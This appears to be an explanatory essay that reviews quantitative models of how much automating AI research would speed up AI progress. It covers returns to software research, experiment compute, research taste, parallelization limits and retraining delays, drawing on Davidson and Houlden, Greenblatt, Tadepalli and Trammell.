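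Lifland made these changes after seeing results from a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. According to Halstead, preliminary results put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on a par with "expert humans" on research-taste tasks whose answers can be checked. If that also held for the open-ended choices researchers make at a leading company, AI research taste would be better than the December model assumed. But AIs are probably easier to train and test on choices with checkable answers, so the result may not carry over.

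The updated model also slows progress by simulating the training run needed to put a new algorithm into use. In the December version, effective compute was training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so a new algorithm made the best AI more capable at once. The change makes very rapid progress after the automation of coding less likely, even if researchers find new algorithms just as fast.

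### When speed and numbers stop mattering

In this model, once AI has automated coding, more AI workers or faster ones add little. With AutomatedCorp's 50-fold increases in speed and headcount, its equations give only a 3.3-fold rise in experiment throughput, or 5-fold if the parallelization penalty did not apply to speed. Raising everyone's research taste to the 99.9th percentile would multiply the gain by another 3.4, about as much as speed and numbers together. The combined speed-up of 11 to 17 is not far below Greenblatt's guess of 20, but much more of it comes from better judgement than in his estimate.

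This follows from how the model divides up research. Researchers spend much of their time planning experiments and interpreting results, and the model represents that work only through T, which measures its quality. In the model, a company with 200,000 excellent AI researchers has the same taste as a company with one, and it makes no difference whether they think about the next experiment for an hour or a subjective year.

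In *AI 2027*, by contrast, Kokotajlo and Lifland's list of speed-ups for the superhuman AI researcher included a factor of 2 to 8 for the better research taste that comes from having more researchers. A larger group can propose more experiments, criticise one another's plans and run only the best. That list also produced the implausible figure of 417, so they had reason to distrust it. Still, leaving the factor out amounts to setting it at exactly 1, which is pessimistic.

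A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* tentatively defended something close to it. Faster thinkers can plan for longer, but the commenter believed that extra planning soon becomes much less useful until new results arrive. If so, the omission matters little, though it would matter more if existing results have many implications that nobody has had time to work out.

Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to think more about bottlenecks in serial speed, since the model treats experiment compute as the bottleneck. Lifland noted that a company with vast amounts of labour could move into research that needs fewer experiments, a possibility the model also leaves out. This was one reason he expected faster progress after coding is automated than the model predicts. He raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of that point from 43 to 60 percent, though he attributed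 much of the change to the automation of chip design and the wider economy.

The parallelization exponent may not suit AI researchers either, because the estimates behind the throughput formula came from questions about human researchers who suddenly get more labour or less compute. A commenter suggested that AI researchers might coordinate better than people, or learn to run each experiment on less compute. A member of the team agreed that the parallelization penalty should ideally differ between people and AI. Removing the penalty entirely would less than double the gain from 100 times the coding labour, so AI researchers could gain more by using less compute per experiment.

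The model also fixes the shares of compute that go to training, experiments and AI coders, whereas a real company would shift chips from coders to experiments once extra coding became nearly useless. One of the model's developers told a commenter that including such shifts would complicate the mathematics and that the team had expected other problems to matter more. He bet that moving chips between the two uses would change the model's rate of progress, which would mean the fixed shares waste some compute.

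### Averaging taste and learning it

Another criticism is that the model uses an average for the company's research taste. A few outstanding researchers set the direction for everyone else, so their judgement probably counts for far more than their share of the headcount. The developers had planned to replace the average but ran out of time. A more faithful version would have to track how much compute each researcher controls and allow for people and AI having complementary strengths.

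Correcting this would lower the speed-up from AI that only matches the best humans. If the best researchers already had so much influence that the company's overall taste was 2 instead of 1.09, an AI with a taste of 3.7 would multiply it by 1.85 rather than 3.4. The initial speed-up for a superhuman AI researcher in the table above would fall from between 10 and 15 to between 5 and 8. AI would have to surpass the best humans before taste could provide the larger gains.

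A deeper objection is that nobody can acquire research taste without experiments. One commenter describes taste as rules of thumb that researchers learn by seeing what works, either in their own experiments or through textbooks and conversations with experts. These rules gradually become less reliable as research moves to larger models and new kinds of data. An AI could learn everything people have written down, but it would then need new experimental results to keep its judgement up to date.

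If this is right, T and X are not independent, because fixed compute limits the number of experiments a company can run, and so how quickly its AI researchers can improve their taste. The model ties AI taste to effective compute, using trends from years in which companies were also running many more experiments. Those trends could overstate how quickly taste would improve at a company that gains labour but no chips. The commenter said it would help settle the matter to know how quickly taste goes out of date as the field advances and how many experiments an AI needs to improve it.

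Another participant thought studies of research ideas generated by language models already showed taste in machine learning about as good as that of a PhD student at a top university, if not better. That would be evidence about where AI taste starts, but not about how fast it improves when experiments are scarce. A direct test would give AI systems different numbers of past experiments to learn from and measure how well they choose the next one in an unfamiliar area.

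## The speed-up with and without a runaway feedback loop

If r, the returns to software research, is above 1, progress keeps accelerating after full automation even without new chips. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, progress slows after the initial jump in speed, though the company may still make several years' worth of progress first.

### A simulation with fixed compute

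Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from the same workforce that Forethought described to its five interviewees, in which 30 AI copies working at 30 times human speed replace each researcher. Compute then stays constant. Without the scaling constants, their equations are:

Ṡ = R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

L = S

- S is the level of software. It doubles when an improvement is worth as much as having twice as many AI researchers.
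- R is research effort, and C is experiment compute.
- L is research labour, which rises in step with software because AI does all the research.
- α is the weight on labour, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

With C fixed, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα−β), so each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before. In these terms, r = λα/β.

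The acceleration can be gradual. In the median case, α is 0.5, λ is 0.6 and r is 1.2, so β is 0.25 and each doubling takes about 3 percent less time than the last. Software would have to double 20 times before the pace of progress doubled. At r = 2.5, five or six doublings would be enough.

### How 900 times the labour became a factor of 8

Davidson and Houlden collected several estimates of the initial speed-up in software progress.

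| Method | Initial speed-up |
|---|---|
| Interviewees' estimates of overall progress, converted to software progress | 10 |
| The same interviewees' estimates of separate gains, such as fewer bugs | 28 |
| Survey behind *AI 2027* on working with less compute | 21 |
| List of mechanisms in *AI 2027* | 5 for a superhuman coder, 417 for a superhuman AI researcher |
| Cobb-Douglas formula | 15 |

The last row separates the effect of having more researchers from the effect of having faster ones. Thirty times as many researchers raise research effort by a factor of 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8. Making each of them 30 times faster raises it by a further factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5, because the parallelization penalty (the exponent of 0.6) does not apply to speed. Together, the two changes raise research effort by a factor of about 15.

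For the simulation, Davidson and Houlden chose a lower range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, because they thought weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements before full automation. The methods in the table also share sources, since the first two estimates come from the same five people and the next two rows come from *AI 2027*. Their agreement on a factor of 10 to 30 is therefore weaker support than it looks.

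### Returns and limits

Davidson and Houlden started their estimate of r from Epoch AI's finding that training efficiency in image recognition doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research input. They then adjusted this figure in five steps.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Better training methods also produce abler researchers | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
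| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware, with easy improvements still to be found at each new scale | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r and estimate a 60 percent chance that it is above 1. The first adjustment alone could determine whether r is above 1, since without it the other steps would end at about 0.6. The starting figure is also uncertain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* notes that counting published papers, a common measure of research input, misses ideas that came from other fields.

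Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could improve by 6 to 16 factors of 10 before reaching its limit, a range they call a massive uncertainty. They assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes about 10^28 operations, while a human brain performs perhaps 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. They allow 2 to 6 factors of 10 for closing that gap. They add more because human learning could itself be much more efficient, since people see little data for the size of their brains and experts spend only part of their time studying their own subject.

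In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of those doublings, so even a runaway loop soon starts to slow down.

### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges. The table shows how often the company made a given amount of progress within a year or within four months.

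| Overall AI progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Overall progress here includes the gains companies normally get from extra compute. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from compute, so with a fixed number of chips, matching three years of overall progress takes six years' worth of software progress at the recent pace. They conclude that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be 3 times as fast as it has been recently, and possibly 10 times. Progress 30 times as fast would require either about 30 factors of 10 in efficiency, far beyond the limits they estimate, or a fundamentally new approach to AI.

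Allowing for the time it takes to retrain models hardly changes the results. In another variation, where AI's contribution builds up over five years, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from about 17 to 32 percent, probably because this version also assumes higher returns and more distant limits.

The choice of the Cobb-Douglas formula matters more. If labour and compute are mild complements (ρ = −0.2, with equal weights), the same workforce produces an initial speed-up of 7.5 instead of 15. At ρ = −0.4, it produces 4.3. Both are within Davidson and Houlden's range of 2 to 32, but complementarity also weakens the feedback loop. At ρ = −0.2, one percent more labour raises research effort by only 0.25 percent after the jump in labour, compared with 0.5 percent before. That would halve r, from 1.2 to 0.6. A company could therefore get close to the median initial speed-up and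 still have no runaway loop.

### Greenblatt's case for a large speed-up when r is below 1

In 2026 Greenblatt argued that automation would probably speed up progress greatly even if r is below 1, for two reasons. Replacing human researchers with many fast AI researchers gives a one-time boost, which takes time to wear off. Extra compute also becomes more valuable after automation, because it can run AI researchers as well as experiments.

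The table uses Davidson and Houlden's equations, with λα = 0.3 and fixed compute, to estimate how long the one-time boost might last. Speed-ups are relative to the recent pace of software progress. The calculations, which are not Greenblatt's, leave out the effect of approaching the limits of software progress. Including it would lower the figures, by about a quarter in the row for r = 1.

| Initial speed-up | r | Years of software progress in the first year | Years of overall progress | Speed-up at the end of the year |
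|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 1 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

At r = 0.7, the feedback loop does not run away, but a company with an initial speed-up of 8 still makes nearly four years of software progress in the first year. A company that starts at 20 makes only about two more years of progress, because it uses up the easy improvements sooner. By the end of the year, the two companies are progressing at almost the same pace.

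Greenblatt made a similar estimate using Davidson and Houlden's model with his own guesses for its parameters. The main version of the model goes straight from no help from AI to full automation. In practice, the AI systems of the preceding months would also have sped up research and taken some of the easy improvements. So he reduced the initial speed-up to the gain over the AI systems that existed eight months before full automation. With that correction, the first year contained about 2.5 years of progress. He didn't use the version in which AI's contribution builds up gradually because he considered its five-year build-up unrealistically long.

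He also looked at an example from the AI Futures Model in which progress falls just short of running away. Even then, a little over two years of progress happens in the year after full automation. AI goes from automating AI research to outperforming the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task that people can do remotely in slightly less than a year.

Over the same year, the speed-up of software research in this example rises from 24 to 270. This is consistent with two years of progress because the speed-up is relative to a company that has the same algorithms but only human researchers, who would also face the harder problems that remain. The AI researchers do about 11 times as much work by the end of the year as at the start, but the growing difficulty of the problems offsets most of the increase.

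Greenblatt suspects that the AI Futures Model somewhat underestimates the one-time boost, because in that model the speed and number of AI researchers affect only coding. A commenter replied that it might still be the better model for this purpose, since it allows for complementarity between labour and compute, while Davidson and Houlden's does not. Both points are fair, but the first implies a larger boost and the second a smaller one.

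Another commenter thought there might be no speed-up. Today's language models learn deep new skills mainly when a company trains the next version. An AI that thinks 200 times as fast as a person would gain little from its speed if the research required skills it could not learn until the next version was trained. Greenblatt replied that this sounded like AI that had automated 98 or 99 percent of research, but the commenter insisted that the AI would do all of the research, only slowly. If full automation includes learning a new subject at least as well as human staff do, the objection is mainly a reason to expect full automation later. But the speed-up could still be smaller, because AI that learns at human speed would not get the full benefit of thinking 30 or 50 times faster.

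### A calculator for steadily growing compute

Greenblatt's second reason is easier to express as a formula. In *Speed-up calculator*, a short post from July 2026, Davidson estimates how much automation would raise the steady rate of software progress if compute kept growing and r stayed below 1. He uses r_cog for returns to research labour with compute fixed, which is the r in the simulation. Here r_all stands for returns when labour and compute grow together.

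Forethought defines returns so that inputs growing at g percent make output grow at g × r percent. With human researchers, software therefore grows at the rate

g_S = r_all · [α · g_L + (1−α) · g_C]

where g_L is the growth rate of the research staff and g_C is the growth rate of compute.

After automation, research labour grows for two reasons. More compute adds labour at the rate γ · g_C, where γ (gamma) is the number of times labour doubles when compute doubles. Better software adds labour at the rate g_S, because it improves the AI researchers. The equation becomes

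g_S = r_all · [α · (g_S + γ · g_C) + (1−α) · g_C]

Now g_S is on both sides. Collecting those terms and writing r_cog for α · r_all gives

g_S = r_all · [α · γ · g_C + (1−α) · g_C] / (1 − r_cog)

Dividing this by the rate with human researchers gives the speed-up:

speed-up = [α · γ · g_C + (1−α) · g_C] / [α · g_L + (1−α) · g_C] × 1 / (1 − r_cog)

The large fraction measures how much faster research inputs grow. The factor 1/(1 − r_cog) comes from the feedback loop, in which each improvement in software produces labour, which produces a further improvement r_cog times as large. If r_cog is below 1, each improvement is smaller than the last, and their total, relative to the first, is 1 + r_cog + r_cog² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r_cog).

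More experiments lead to better software, which adds research labour but not chips. The feedback loop therefore runs only through labour, so the denominator contains only the returns to labour. Davidson's post defines γ by the productivity of each researcher but uses γ · g_C for the entire growth of labour, so γ has to cover extra copies as well as more capable ones.

### From 4.5 to 3.3

In an earlier example, Davidson assumed that labour and compute had equal weights and had been growing at the same rate. After automation, each doubling of compute would double research labour twice, once through more copies and once through better-trained ones. Labour would then grow twice as fast as before, and total research inputs would grow 1.5 times as fast. He assumed r_all was about 1.33, which makes r_cog about 0.67 and the feedback factor 3. Software would therefore progress 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 times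 as fast as before.

Overall progress would speed up less than software progress, because compute would keep growing at its old rate. If software and compute each provide half of normal progress, the overall speed-up is 0.5 + 0.5 × 4.5, or 2.75. With r_cog at 0.5, the feedback factor would be only 2, so software progress would be 3 times as fast and overall progress twice as fast.

Davidson later gave a quick best guess of 3.3 for software progress, which corresponds to about 2.1 for overall progress. The result is very sensitive to r_cog. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the feedback factor from 2 to 5, and the factor grows without limit as r_cog approaches 1. Davidson and Houlden's range for the same quantity is 0.4 to 3.6, so the calculator covers only its lower part.

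The steady speed-up also depends entirely on new chips, because after automation every term in the formula for g_S contains g_C. If compute grew only half as fast as before, the 4.5 in Davidson's example would become 2.25 relative to today's pace. If compute stopped growing, the steady rate would be zero and only the one-time boost would remain. Greenblatt warns that chip supply may be growing much more slowly by the time AI automates research. Human researchers would then make slower progress too, so a given speed-up would apply to a lower baseline.

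### Why the calculator gives so much less than 20

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt's best guess was that a sudden jump in labour would cause a speed-up of about 20 times. The calculator doesn't include such a jump. Its result depends only on the growth of labour and compute, so it is the same whether AI researchers think 5 or 50 times as fast as people, and whether the company starts with a thousand of them or a million.

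Both figures could describe the same company at different times. Suppose progress jumps to 20 times the normal pace and then follows Davidson's 4.5 example, with compute growing 3.3-fold a year and λ at 0.6. The speed-up falls to about 6 after one year and 5 after two, and continues toward 4.5. In the first year, the company makes as much software progress as it would in about nine and a half years at the normal pace. If half of normal AI progress comes from compute, that is about five years of AI progress overall.

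The estimate of five years of overall progress in the first year is about twice Greenblatt's 2.5 years, mainly because it includes growth in compute and doesn't account for earlier AI systems having already made the easiest improvements. A speed-up should be given with a date and a baseline, because 20 times the human rate on the first day, five years of overall progress in the first year and 2.75 times the overall rate in the long run can all be true of the same scenario.

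### More copies or abler ones

Better algorithms can let the same chips run more AI researchers, or faster or more capable ones. Davidson and Houlden cite Greenblatt's rough estimate that a million-fold increase in effective compute might turn 30,000 researchers working at 30 times human speed into 30 million working at 120 times human speed, each far more capable than the best human expert. At λ = 0.6, the extra copies would be worth a 63-fold increase in speed, on top of the fourfold increase in actual speed. These figures leave out the gain in capability, which can't be converted into speed as simply.

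Davidson and Houlden's model has only one measure of software, so they have to convert gains in researchers' ability into an equivalent number of extra researchers. They ask how many additional average researchers would speed up progress as much as a small increase in everyone's ability, then assume that the same ratio holds at every higher level of ability. Their median values imply that training AI researchers with ten times the effective compute would make research about four times as fast. Davidson later recalculated this from the *AI 2027* survey of researchers and got only 2.2 times, and he acknowledged that the model might give ability too much weight. A lower value would reduce r.

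Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to the conversion itself. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute, so it determines the effective size of the AI workforce.

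Research tasks complement one another in this model, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research capacity only about sixfold, because people still have to do the rest. If AI can do 90 percent, the limit is about 370 times the original capacity. Capacity also cannot exceed the combined supply of human and AI labour. A company whose chips provide nine times as much labour as its staff can therefore reach at most ten times its original capacity, however many tasks AI can do.

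A runaway loop therefore needs both kinds of improvement to be fast enough. If only efficiency improves quickly, the remaining human tasks hold research back. If only capability does, the company spreads the same AI labour over more and more tasks. Tadepalli calculates returns for each, and both must be above 1:

- **Efficiency:** 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. This is the growth of AI efficiency divided by the growth of research staff.
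- **Capability:** 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate uses the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete half the time, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, according to the evaluation organisation METR. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work still left to people, and credits algorithms with a little under half of the growth in task length.

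Both conditions hold in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, and in another 37 percent only efficiency falls short. Tadepalli cautions that 49 percent is not the probability of a runaway loop, because the figure depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The model also leaves out experiment compute, so it can be used to test whether AI labour could grow fast enough, but not whether a shortage of experiments would make that labour less useful.

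In Tadepalli's equations, AI never quite does every task. But a company that has fully automated its research has no human tasks left to slow it down, so only the efficiency condition still matters. Tadepalli's 1.07 is then close to Davidson and Houlden's 1.2, although the two figures measure different things. Tadepalli counts it as an efficiency gain when AI gets better at a task it can already do, but estimates efficiency mainly from the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a science test. That method could miss much of the value of better research. When Davidson and Houlden exclude gains in ability from their estimate, they get a value between 1 and 2.

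Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of 10, and this input accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's result, more than all the other inputs combined. When the simulations are ranked by efficiency growth, the feedback loop runs away in 85 percent of the fastest fifth and in none of the slowest fifth.

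## Steps that more researchers cannot shorten

Under the Jones law, enough researchers can produce any rate of progress. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that this is implausible. He sets out the full model in an accompanying paper.

His example is a factory that makes robots and wants to make them faster or more cheaply. Its engineers have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over, before productivity doubles. Productivity will not double within ten minutes, no matter how many engineers there are. Yet if doubling it normally takes a year and λ is 0.7, the Jones law implies that 5.5 million times as many engineers could do it in ten minutes.

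Better tools could shorten the process. An accurate simulator of the production line, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for anything that helps researchers divide, coordinate and recombine their work. He includes Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

The standard models extrapolate a long way. In one calculation for the whole economy, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade, to almost 10 million times its initial size, while λ stays at 0.75. This gives more than 300 years' worth of technological progress in ten years. A note in the paper credits Trammell with the point that AI researchers might do the most easily divided tasks first, leaving those that are harder to divide. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for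 something similar by lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.3 as a company grows. Trammell's limit is stricter, because λ is effectively zero beyond a certain number of researchers until better tools raise that number.

### A ceiling that rises with technology

In the notation of the Jones law, a simplified version of the model is

Ȧ = ν · min(L, P)^λ · A^φ

Here L is the research input a company has, and P is the most it can use with its present parallelization technology. Trammell thinks L has usually been smaller than P. If so, there is historical evidence about how progress responds to more researchers, but very little about how large P is.

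After full automation, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows quickly. Trammell describes three possible outcomes, depending on how fast P grows. The last two columns of the table, which are not his, show how much P grows each time software efficiency doubles, assuming L doubles too.

| Outcome | Trammell's condition | Growth in P if r = 1.2 | Growth in P if r = 2.5 |
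|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway loop without delay | P improves at least as fast as research input | 2-fold or more | 2-fold or more |
| Slower runaway loop | P improves faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research input | 1.78- to 2-fold | 1.32- to 2-fold |
| Faster growth that does not keep accelerating | P improves only fast enough for steady exponential growth | 1.78-fold | 1.32-fold |

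Once P is smaller than L, the growth rate of software is proportional to P^λ · A^(φ−1). Progress then accelerates only if P grows by more than a factor of 2^(1/r) each time software doubles, because only then does the growth in P outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If P grows by less, progress slows down.

At r = 1.2, the median in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, progress would not accelerate if parallelization technology lagged even slightly behind software. At r = 2.5, it could lag much further behind and progress would still accelerate, though more slowly than without the lag. Nobody knows how fast parallelization technology improves, though Trammell has proposed an experiment that could help measure it.

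Two separate problems determine the ceiling. Researchers have to coordinate their thinking, and experiments contain steps that can only happen one after another.

### How many copies can work together

A million AI researchers are useful only if they make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Trammell thinks this may be much easier for them than for people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and project history, and can exchange code and experimental results without years of training. He therefore expects a large one-time rise in the number of researchers who can work together when AI takes over the research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make a similar prediction in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

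Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, is more pessimistic. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he argues that adding agents and compute brings more and more loss and repetition, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential. Someone directing three or four AI agents gets far more done than someone working alone. Some people could use 30 or 40 well, but very few could come up with 300 or 400 tasks a day. Lambert expects AI models to have the same problem soon.

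The limit he describes comes from human supervision, and it would be much looser under full automation. A company could add AI managers as easily as AI workers, but it cannot add top human researchers that easily. If every manager directed four others, a workforce of 200,000 would need about nine levels of management. That would still cause delays and misunderstandings, but the work would not depend on how many ideas one person could supply.

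Lambert also points out that people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute, though he does not expect this to cause much friction. He argues that AI agents are good at improving a single measure, while the best researchers make many improvements work together in one model. He estimates that more than 90 percent of the difficulty of later-stage training lies in getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. If he is right, full automation is further away, but this has little bearing on how fast research would go once AI could do this work too.

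His point about repetition is harder to dismiss. Trammell agrees that the similarity between copies is a severe limitation today. He writes that even if every copy of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, their biases would be highly correlated. He adds that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

A formula from statistics gives an idea of the possible loss. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of c, the average of N judgements is as accurate as the average of

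N / [1 + (N−1) · c]

independent judgements. At c = 0.1, 50 copies are worth about 8.5 independent judges, and even a million are worth fewer than 10. Lowering c to 0.01 would raise that limit to 100. Research is more than averaging opinions, and writing code for a known design suffers much less from shared blind spots than choosing what to build. For choices of direction, however, making copies differ from one another may be worth more than adding them. Trammell expects companies to manage this eventually, because neural networks are far easier to change than human brains.

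### Turning surplus copies into speed

A company with more copies than it can coordinate can run fewer copies on more chips each, so that they think faster. Greenblatt estimates that, from where companies are now, giving a copy four times the compute makes it run about twice as fast. On fixed hardware, doubling the speed of AI researchers would therefore mean running a quarter as many.

If a company runs a quarter as many researchers at twice the speed, the total amount of thinking falls by half, but the researchers waste less of it on coordination. If effective labour is s · N^λ, where s is research speed and N is the number of researchers, this change multiplies it by 2 · 4^(−λ). Effective labour rises by 32 percent at λ = 0.3, stays the same at λ = 0.5 and falls by 24 percent at λ = 0.7.

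The table applies this estimate to Davidson and Houlden's Cobb-Douglas example, in which 30 times as many researchers working 30 times as fast speed up research 15-fold. It adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once.

| Most researchers the company can use, relative to today | Speed-up if surplus chips stay idle | Speed-up if surplus chips make the others faster |
|---|---|---|
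| 30 times | 15 | 15 |
| 5 times | 8.9 | 14 |
| Same number | 5.5 | 13 |

If the exchange rate held, the initial speed-up would be almost as large even if a ceiling made every additional researcher useless. The exchange would also reduce the effect of Trammell's ceiling in the longer run. When software efficiency doubles, the company could make its existing researchers 1.41 times as fast. Doubling the number of researchers instead would speed up research only slightly more, by a factor of 1.52 at λ = 0.6.

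The last row is optimistic, though. It requires 30 times the compute per researcher and a working speed 164 times a person's, which are much larger changes than Greenblatt's estimate describes. A language model generates each word only after the previous one, so at some point extra chips will stop making it faster.

A model that generates text quickly may still be a slow researcher. Eth and Davidson consider the possibility that the first AI able to automate research will need thousands of seconds of thinking to do as much useful work as a human expert does in one second. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand experts. More copies could raise total output to compensate, but each would still be slow at any problem it could not share with others.

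### Experiments that have to wait for one another

Faster thinking reduces the need for coordination, but it cannot shorten an experiment already running. Training runs and experiments include calculations that depend on the results of earlier ones. Trammell calls this serial depth. With more chips, a company can run more experiments at the same time, but to shorten each one it needs a technical advance, such as faster chips.

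Suppose a project needs 20 rounds of experiments, and researchers need the results of each round to plan the next. Each round takes four days of human work and one day of computation that adding chips cannot shorten.

| Researchers and chips | Days for 20 rounds | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 100 | 1 |
| Researchers 30 times as fast | 22.7 | 4.4 |
| Researchers 164 times as fast | 20.5 | 4.9 |
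| Researchers 30 times as fast, chips twice as fast | 12.7 | 7.9 |

Making researchers a further five-plus times faster saves about two days, while doubling the speed of the chips saves ten. An algorithm that needed half as many consecutive calculations would also save ten days, and AI researchers might be able to find one.

With enough chips, the company could also start later rounds before it knew the earlier results. If each result left two possible next experiments, it could complete three rounds in a day by running seven experiments instead of three. To complete all 20 rounds in a day, it would need about a million experiments. Trammell considers the extreme case, in which a company tries every possible model and keeps the best. A model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions. With present technology, just storing them would take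 a structure too large for light to cross within the age of the universe.

A company could also shorten each experiment, without using more compute, by spreading it over more chips. Instead of running ten experiments side by side for ten days, each on 1,000 chips, it could run them one after another, each for a day on 10,000 chips. All ten would still take ten days, but researchers could use each result to design the next experiment.

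Greenblatt thinks present methods are well suited to shortening training runs by adding chips, because AI companies have settled on training algorithms that can use very large numbers of chips at once. He guesses that having four times as many chips is about as useful as having chips a little over three times as fast. That suggests steps that must run one after another do little to slow laboratories at present. But people at these laboratories need time to plan the next experiment anyway. Researchers who needed only an hour to plan would benefit from much shorter runs, and it is unclear how far companies could shorten them by adding chips.

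### The time a training run takes

Training a new leading model took about three months in early 2025. AIs doing the research can discover better training methods during that time, but they do not become more capable until a new model is ready. At ten times the human rate of progress, they would find two and a half years' worth of improvements during one run.

Eth and Davidson argue that training time delays a runaway loop but probably does not prevent it. In their simplest calculation, each training run takes k times as long as the one before. If the first run takes T months and k is below 1, any number of runs can finish within T/(1−k) months. With a first run of two months, the limit is 20 months at k = 0.9 and eight months at k = 0.75.

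To shorten each training run, the company has to give up some of the capability it would gain from better algorithms. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, for example, it could cut training time to a third and use the remaining factor of 10 to train a larger model. Progress then accelerates more slowly than it would if new algorithms took effect immediately.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, estimates how much retraining would delay acceleration. In his median case at the time, software had to double five times before the pace of software progress doubled. A sixth doubling would be enough to halve training time too, because a company could train an equally capable model with half the compute. Acceleration would therefore take about 20 percent longer.

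Retraining always adds one to the number of times software must double for progress to double in speed, so it matters most when acceleration is fastest. If one doubling would otherwise be enough, retraining would raise the number to two. The median case of Davidson's later simulation with Houlden requires 20 doublings, so retraining would add only 5 percent.

This calculation assumes that companies have already shortened their training runs by the time AI automates research. Davidson also built a spreadsheet model in which automation comes suddenly. The model starts with an AI trained with 10^29 operations, when software progress is already about ten times as fast as in early 2025. Half the compute then goes to research and half to continuous retraining. In the version without retraining, all the compute goes to research, and better algorithms take effect at once.

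The table gives the number of months until software becomes infinitely good in the model. In practice, progress would reach some other limit first.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First training run of 100 days | First training run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | Not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the process about three times as long if the first run takes 100 days, and at least twice as long if it takes 30. But the version with retraining also uses only half as much compute for research, which by itself would double the time. So the wait for better models causes only part of the delay, and perhaps very little of it with 30-day runs.

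In the 100-day version, the AI's total effective training grows only 1.6-fold in the first 60 days, because two more months of training add little to the 100 days it already had. Davidson concludes that a runaway loop is unlikely to finish within ten months unless companies have shortened their training runs beforehand or can improve AI substantially without retraining. Better prompts, brief fine-tuning and more efficient ways to run a model could all help, but his spreadsheet leaves them out.

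Companies also have some choice in how long they train. Eth and Davidson expect them to prefer shorter runs when progress is fast, since a model that takes months to train might be out of date by the time it is finished. But Davidson warns that retraining could cause a much longer delay if companies cannot divide the work among enough chips. Training is a long series of small updates to the model, each starting from the result of the last. An algorithm that reduces the compute needed for each update, but not the number of updates, may leave the run almost as long as before.

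### Fast thinking and slow learning

Long training runs would be a bigger problem if AI researchers could learn difficult new skills only when the company trained their successor. Because of this concern, a commenter told Greenblatt that fully automated research might not speed up at all.

Suppose each stage of a research project requires a new skill, which a person needs six months to learn and another six months to apply. AI researchers who think 200 times as fast need a three-month training run to learn the skill, but can then apply it in about a day. They complete four stages in one year instead of four, so the speed-up is about 4, not 200. If people needed only one month to learn the skill and two to apply it, there would be no speed-up.

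On this view, AI would be faster than people at some kinds of research and slower at others. It would soon use up the easy improvements that require only familiar skills. The commenter still thought AI might invent a faster way to learn at any time, and gave a 50 percent chance that by 2032 or 2033 AI will learn faster than human researchers and greatly speed up research.

Greenblatt doubted that AI could get stuck in this state. He thought that AI at the true limits of present methods would be capable enough, despite some weaknesses, to find better methods. He also argued that even fully automating research within the present approach would require AI that was at least fairly good at making significant advances. This is a reasonable argument that the slow period would end, but it doesn't establish how long the period would last or how fast research would go in the meantime.

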